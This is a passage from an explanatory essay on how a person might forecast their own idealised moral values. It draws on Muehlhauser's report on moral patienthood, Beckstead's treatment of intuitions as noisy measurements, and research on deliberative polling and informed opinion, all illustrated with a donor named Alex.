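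Letting Alex decide is closest to Carlsmith's view, and it gives her a way to proceed when the other responses don't provide an answer. Some choices would still be mistakes by her own standards, such as giving the money to a fraudulent charity if she cares about saving lives. But the view gives her no reason to think she could choose wrongly between her brother and the strangers, and she asked for help because she thought she could. The view is also less definite about the piano than it first appears. If Alex can reject an idealised self even when every method leads to it, she can reject all three and start taking lessons.

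## How can someone apply the approach to their own moral judgements?

Alex has to decide what to do with her $10,000 long before anyone could create Anna, Beth and Cleo, so she can only guess what idealised versions of herself would say. Muehlhauser was in a similar position in 2017, when he advised the Open Philanthropy Project on which beings deserve moral concern. If fish deserve it, for example, a grant to improve conditions on fish farms might do a lot of good.

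In his *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood*, Muehlhauser said that he was forecasting his own idealised values, not analysing a concept or looking for objective moral facts. Such a forecast is easier than decoding the process behind a moral question. Similarly, a doctor can often predict that a patient will recover without understanding everything going on in her body.

### Thousands of advisers

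Muehlhauser worried that he would treat the forecast as a fantasy and make up whatever felt nice, so he tried to make the scenario concrete. In his scenario, a machine in the distant future scans his brain without damaging it, and a computer runs a model that behaves almost exactly as he does. He doesn't expect anything like this to happen, but he thinks it is physically possible and that he can describe it in enough detail to make a forecast.

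Someone then copies the model thousands of times. Some copies share a virtual world and others live in separate ones. They learn facts, work through moral arguments and have various experiences, in different orders. They also talk to copies of people with other values, and to chatbots that imitate people nobody could scan, such as people from the past. The computers run thousands of times faster than a brain, so the copies can think for a very long time while only a few months pass for everyone else. Finally, they discuss which values seem best, make deals with one another, and explain to the original Muehlhauser what they think he should value, though he doesn't have to accept their advice.

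Varying the order of the experiences is a sensible precaution because order seems to affect even philosophers' judgements. But the scenario doesn't specify how many copies should work in malaria wards and how many should study the piano, and the copies' advice may depend on those numbers.

To forecast this advice, Muehlhauser would use several kinds of evidence:

- **His present intuitions.** He would trust some more than others. For instance, he doesn't endorse his disgust at spiders.
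- **The intuitions he might have had.** He would ask how he would feel about a practice if he had grown up where it was common, or in another century, or with a greater tendency to depression. He would also ask whether each of these seems a legitimate way to form a moral view.
- **Changes in other people's values.** People's moral concern has expanded as human knowledge has grown, which might very weakly suggest that his own would expand if he learned more.
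- **Changes in his own values.** He had come to care about more of the animal kingdom and to think more globally.

He warned that the changes in values might have other causes. Societies have become richer as well as more knowledgeable, and someone who befriends animal advocates will probably hear more arguments for caring about animals than against.

Muehlhauser called this the "extreme effort" version of his method and admitted that he very rarely did all of it. For the judgements in his report, he used whichever steps seemed likely to improve his forecast quickly. One judgement was about a short computer program that keeps adding 1 to a number called "my_pain" and printing the total. He didn't care about the program at all. If we rename the number "my_pleasure", the program does the same thing except for the word it prints, so anyone who pities the first program is responding to the number's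 name.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers invented a harder case, a man called Phenumb who has goals and knows when he has failed, but never feels satisfied or disappointed. Carruthers thought it obvious that Phenumb deserves moral concern. Muehlhauser agreed at first, but on reflection he leaned towards thinking that Phenumb doesn't, if none of his experiences are pleasant or unpleasant. Carruthers would call this an illusion. He thinks we can't imagine a frustrated desire without imagining a feeling, so we wrongly conclude that a frustrated desire without a feeling doesn't matter. So Muehlhauser's second thoughts might be closer to his idealised view than his first reaction was, or further from it.

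In *AMA about Open Philanthropy’s new report on consciousness and moral patienthood*, an online question session that June, Muehlhauser said his best guess was that he would end up caring about beings with pleasant or unpleasant conscious experiences. A reader asked why Open Philanthropy should rely on his personal preferences instead of directly investigating which beings matter. He replied that if the universe contains no objective values, there are only creatures that value things and facts about what they would value on reflection. This explains why he studied idealised preferences, but not why anyone else should act on his. He said that his colleagues disagreed with some of his moral intuitions and didn't base their grants on them alone.

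### Intuitions as measurements

Muehlhauser took his way of handling errors from Beckstead (2013), a philosophy thesis on the importance of the far future. A scientist who measures something several times can plot the results and draw a curve to predict new ones. If her instrument is imperfect, the best curve will probably miss some of the points. A curve with enough bends could go through all of them but would usually make worse predictions.

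In Beckstead's model, moral intuitions are the points and moral theories are the curves fitted to them. Roger's reaction to the pleasure machines is some evidence against his definition of "morally good", but it might not be enough to refute it. We would have to know how reliable such reactions are and how well the definition handles other cases. Beckstead does think a few counterexamples are very powerful. For example, average utilitarianism, which says an outcome is better if people's average well-being is higher, implies that we could improve a world where everyone is in agony by adding people whose agony is slightly less severe.

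The model also combines intuitions with what we expected before we had them. Suppose Alex wants to forecast how much concern her idealised self would have for fish. On her scale, 0 is her guess before thinking about particular cases, and higher numbers mean more concern. This guess has an error variance of 1, so it is typically wrong by about 1 point. She then considers ten cases, such as a trout on a hook and a goldfish in a tiny bowl, and her reactions average 2. Each reaction has an error variance of 4, so it is typically wrong by about 2 points.

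If the errors follow the usual bell curve, her best estimate is:

estimate = 2 / (1 + V)

V is the error variance of the average reaction. If n reactions each have an error variance of 4, and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, then:

V = (4 / n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

If the errors are independent, ρ is 0, V is 0.4 and the estimate is 2 / 1.4, or about 1.43. But suppose Alex loved her pet goldfish as a child, and this affects all ten reactions. If this raises ρ to 0.5, V rises to 2.2 and the estimate falls to 2 / 3.2, or about 0.63. The chance that her idealised self would be more concerned about fish than she first guessed falls from over 99% to about 77%.

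| Reactions, averaging 2 | V | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One | 4 | 0.40 |
| Ten, with independent errors | 0.4 | 1.43 |
| Ten, with errors correlated at 0.5 | 2.2 | 0.63 |
| A thousand, with errors correlated at 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.67 |
| Two unrelated groups of five, correlated at 0.5 within each group | 1.2 | 0.91 |

With this much correlation, Alex learns no more from even a thousand reactions than from two independent ones. Beckstead compares the problem to a faulty compass that someone has set to point roughly where it pointed earlier. If you watched it for an hour, you would learn a lot about that setting but not much about where north is.

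The last row of the table shows why it helps to use different kinds of cases. Alex could replace half of her examples with ones that don't remind her of her goldfish. For the same reason, Beckstead thinks we learn more from several kinds of counterexample to a theory than from many versions of the same counterexample.

This is a problem for one of Muehlhauser's own exercises. He imagined the hero of a simple puzzle game and added features one at a time, including the ability to plan a route, sensors that detect damage and a "brain" that receives their signals. He didn't think any of these versions deserved moral concern. The exercise is a good way to find out whether a particular feature matters to him. But if he finds it hard to take a cartoon character seriously, his sixth answer will probably be wrong for the same reason as his first. The six answers together are then much weaker evidence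 than six independent judgements would be.

Beckstead concludes that when our intuitions share a bias, we should rely more on our prior views, including any preference for simple theories. However, Alex's prior views about fish may also come from her childhood. Beckstead also thinks our judgements about general principles, like our judgements about cases, are less reliable than most people believe. A preference for simplicity is also hard to justify when Alex is forecasting her own idealised values, which may be as complicated as Yudkowsky expects.

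It is also unclear where Alex would get a figure like 0.5. She can't check her reactions against the views of her idealised self the way a scientist can check a thermometer in boiling water. If her ten reactions are similar, they may share a bias or all be right. The calculation is still a useful warning against counting similar intuitions as independent, but its exact results depend on numbers she would have to guess.

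### What happens to people who learn more?

Political scientists have tried to estimate how people's opinions would change if they knew more. Scott Althaus's *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* discusses "enlightened preferences", which Jane Mansbridge defined as what people would want if they had perfect information, including knowledge of how each choice would turn out. Her definition is close to Sidgwick's idea of a man's future good.

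Nobody has perfect information, so researchers compare people who know more with people who know less. According to Econlib (2008), an economics website, they usually test people's knowledge with questions such as how many senators each state has. They also ask about policies and record details such as income, sex and party. Suppose 60% of poorly informed nurses support a new tax, compared with 40% of well-informed nurses who are similar in other respects. Researchers using this method would predict that support among the poorly informed nurses would fall to 40% if they were as well informed as the others.

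Althaus used American surveys from 1988 and 1992 and found that the public seemed more progressive on some issues, and more conservative on others, than it would if everyone were equally well informed. *Erikson, Althaus, and Why I'm Grateful to be in Econ*, a blog post sympathetic to his work, says that differences between well-informed people and others remained after Althaus allowed for many other characteristics, but that the political scientist Robert Erikson was not convinced. Most people who know a lot about politics chose to learn it, and whatever made them curious may also have shaped their opinions, so teaching the same facts to other people might not have the same effect. Knowing political facts, such as how many senators there are, is also very different from knowing how every choice would turn out.

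Experiments can give better evidence of cause and effect. In deliberative polling, researchers survey a random sample of people, bring them together to discuss the issues and question experts, then survey them again. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes one such poll, America in One Room. In September 2019, 523 American voters completed a long weekend of discussion in Dallas. They received briefing papers with arguments on both sides and talked in groups of about 13. A control group of 844 answered the same survey questions without attending.

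Republicans and Democrats had been sharply divided on 26 of the policy proposals. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) report that the two parties' average views moved significantly closer on 20 of them. Some changes were as large as 40 percentage points, among Republicans on the toughest immigration proposals and among Democrats on the most ambitious redistribution plans. On average, participants moved to the right on the economy and to the left on the other four subjects. The control group's views hardly changed.

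Ten months later, most of the change in participants' policy opinions had gone, and the rest seemed to disappear when they were compared with the control group. If Alex had attended, she would have to decide whether her views on the last day or those from the following summer were better evidence of what her idealised self would think. She might have gone back to her old views because she forgot good arguments, which an idealised self with a better memory wouldn't do. Or friendly people in her group might have swayed her, and their influence wore off once she got home. The questionnaires were confidential, which should have reduced the pressure to agree with the group, but people can be influenced without noticing it.

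The weekend may have had a more lasting effect on voting. In October 2020, participants favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points, compared with 3.8 points in the control group. The researchers think deliberation made people more politically engaged, which affected how they voted. Similarly, an experience might change how Alex acts for longer than it changes her answers to particular questions.

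It isn't clear which part of the weekend changed people's minds. The 2021 paper reports that when researchers tested the parts separately in earlier deliberative polls, people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all. This seems to conflict with Althaus's results. Perhaps people need years of information before their views change, or perhaps the well-informed people in his surveys held different views for some other reason. If discussion is what changes people's minds, it may matter more that Muehlhauser's copies argue with one another than that they learn more facts.

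These studies are also mostly about policies, so they may tell us little about people's deepest values. A voter who stops supporting a tax because she learns it raises less money than she thought may still care about exactly the same things.

### Forecasts that nobody can score

Nobody will ever find out what Muehlhauser's copies would have told him, so he can't learn which of his methods work the way weather forecasters can, by checking whether it rained. He tried to follow research on good forecasting and did several hours of training in judging how confident to be, but that training relies on questions with known answers. Without such answers, he could go on making the same mistake for years. A detailed scenario may make him take the question more seriously, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing.

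His partial solution was to make some forecasts he could check, such as what he would think about various moral cases in two months. Doing the same would at least show Alex how stable her judgements are. If she is often 90% sure that she will still disapprove of something, but changes her mind half the time, she should be less confident in her longer-term forecasts too. She might also discover that her judgements of her brother depend on how well she has slept.

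However, the easiest way to predict your views two months from now is to assume they will stay the same. If Alex's moral judgements were as stable over two months as the survey answers in Park and colleagues' study were over two weeks, she could get about 80% of her forecasts right without thinking about them. The same rule would be useless for predicting her idealised self, because she would have to assume that the improvements would make no difference.

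Small, steady changes are another problem. Suppose Alex's concern for fish rises by 0.005 points a month, while her mood moves it up or down by about a point from day to day. After two months the steady rise would be only 0.01 points, too small for her to notice. After a century of thinking it would be 6 points, much larger than the effect of her mood on any particular day. Someone could therefore predict Alex's moods very well without knowing where her views would eventually go.

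A better test would imitate part of the idealisation. Alex could choose ten books about ethics, write down how she expects each one to change her view of a particular question, and pick three at random to read. Those three results would give her some idea of how far to trust her forecasts about the other seven. She could also try this with conversations, or with a month of volunteering. Having written a forecast might make her want to prove it right. She could reduce this risk by asking a friend to make the forecasts and keep them secret until she had answered.

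This would test whether Alex can predict how she responds to arguments and experiences, which is much more relevant than whether she can predict next month's mood. But three books are a small sample of what her idealised self would read, and she would still have the same brain afterwards. She would learn very little from it about how she would respond if she became much cleverer or lived for a thousand years.

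We could also forecast views that someone may actually come to hold. *Future-proof ethics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an approach for people who want to make decisions they will approve of after more thinking and learning, or that future generations won't find abhorrent. Alex could predict what she will think in twenty years about how she spent the $10,000, and she may be able to check. That would show whether her forecast was right, but not whether her values had improved. She might regret not buying the piano because she had learned something important about her life, or because she had become more selfish.
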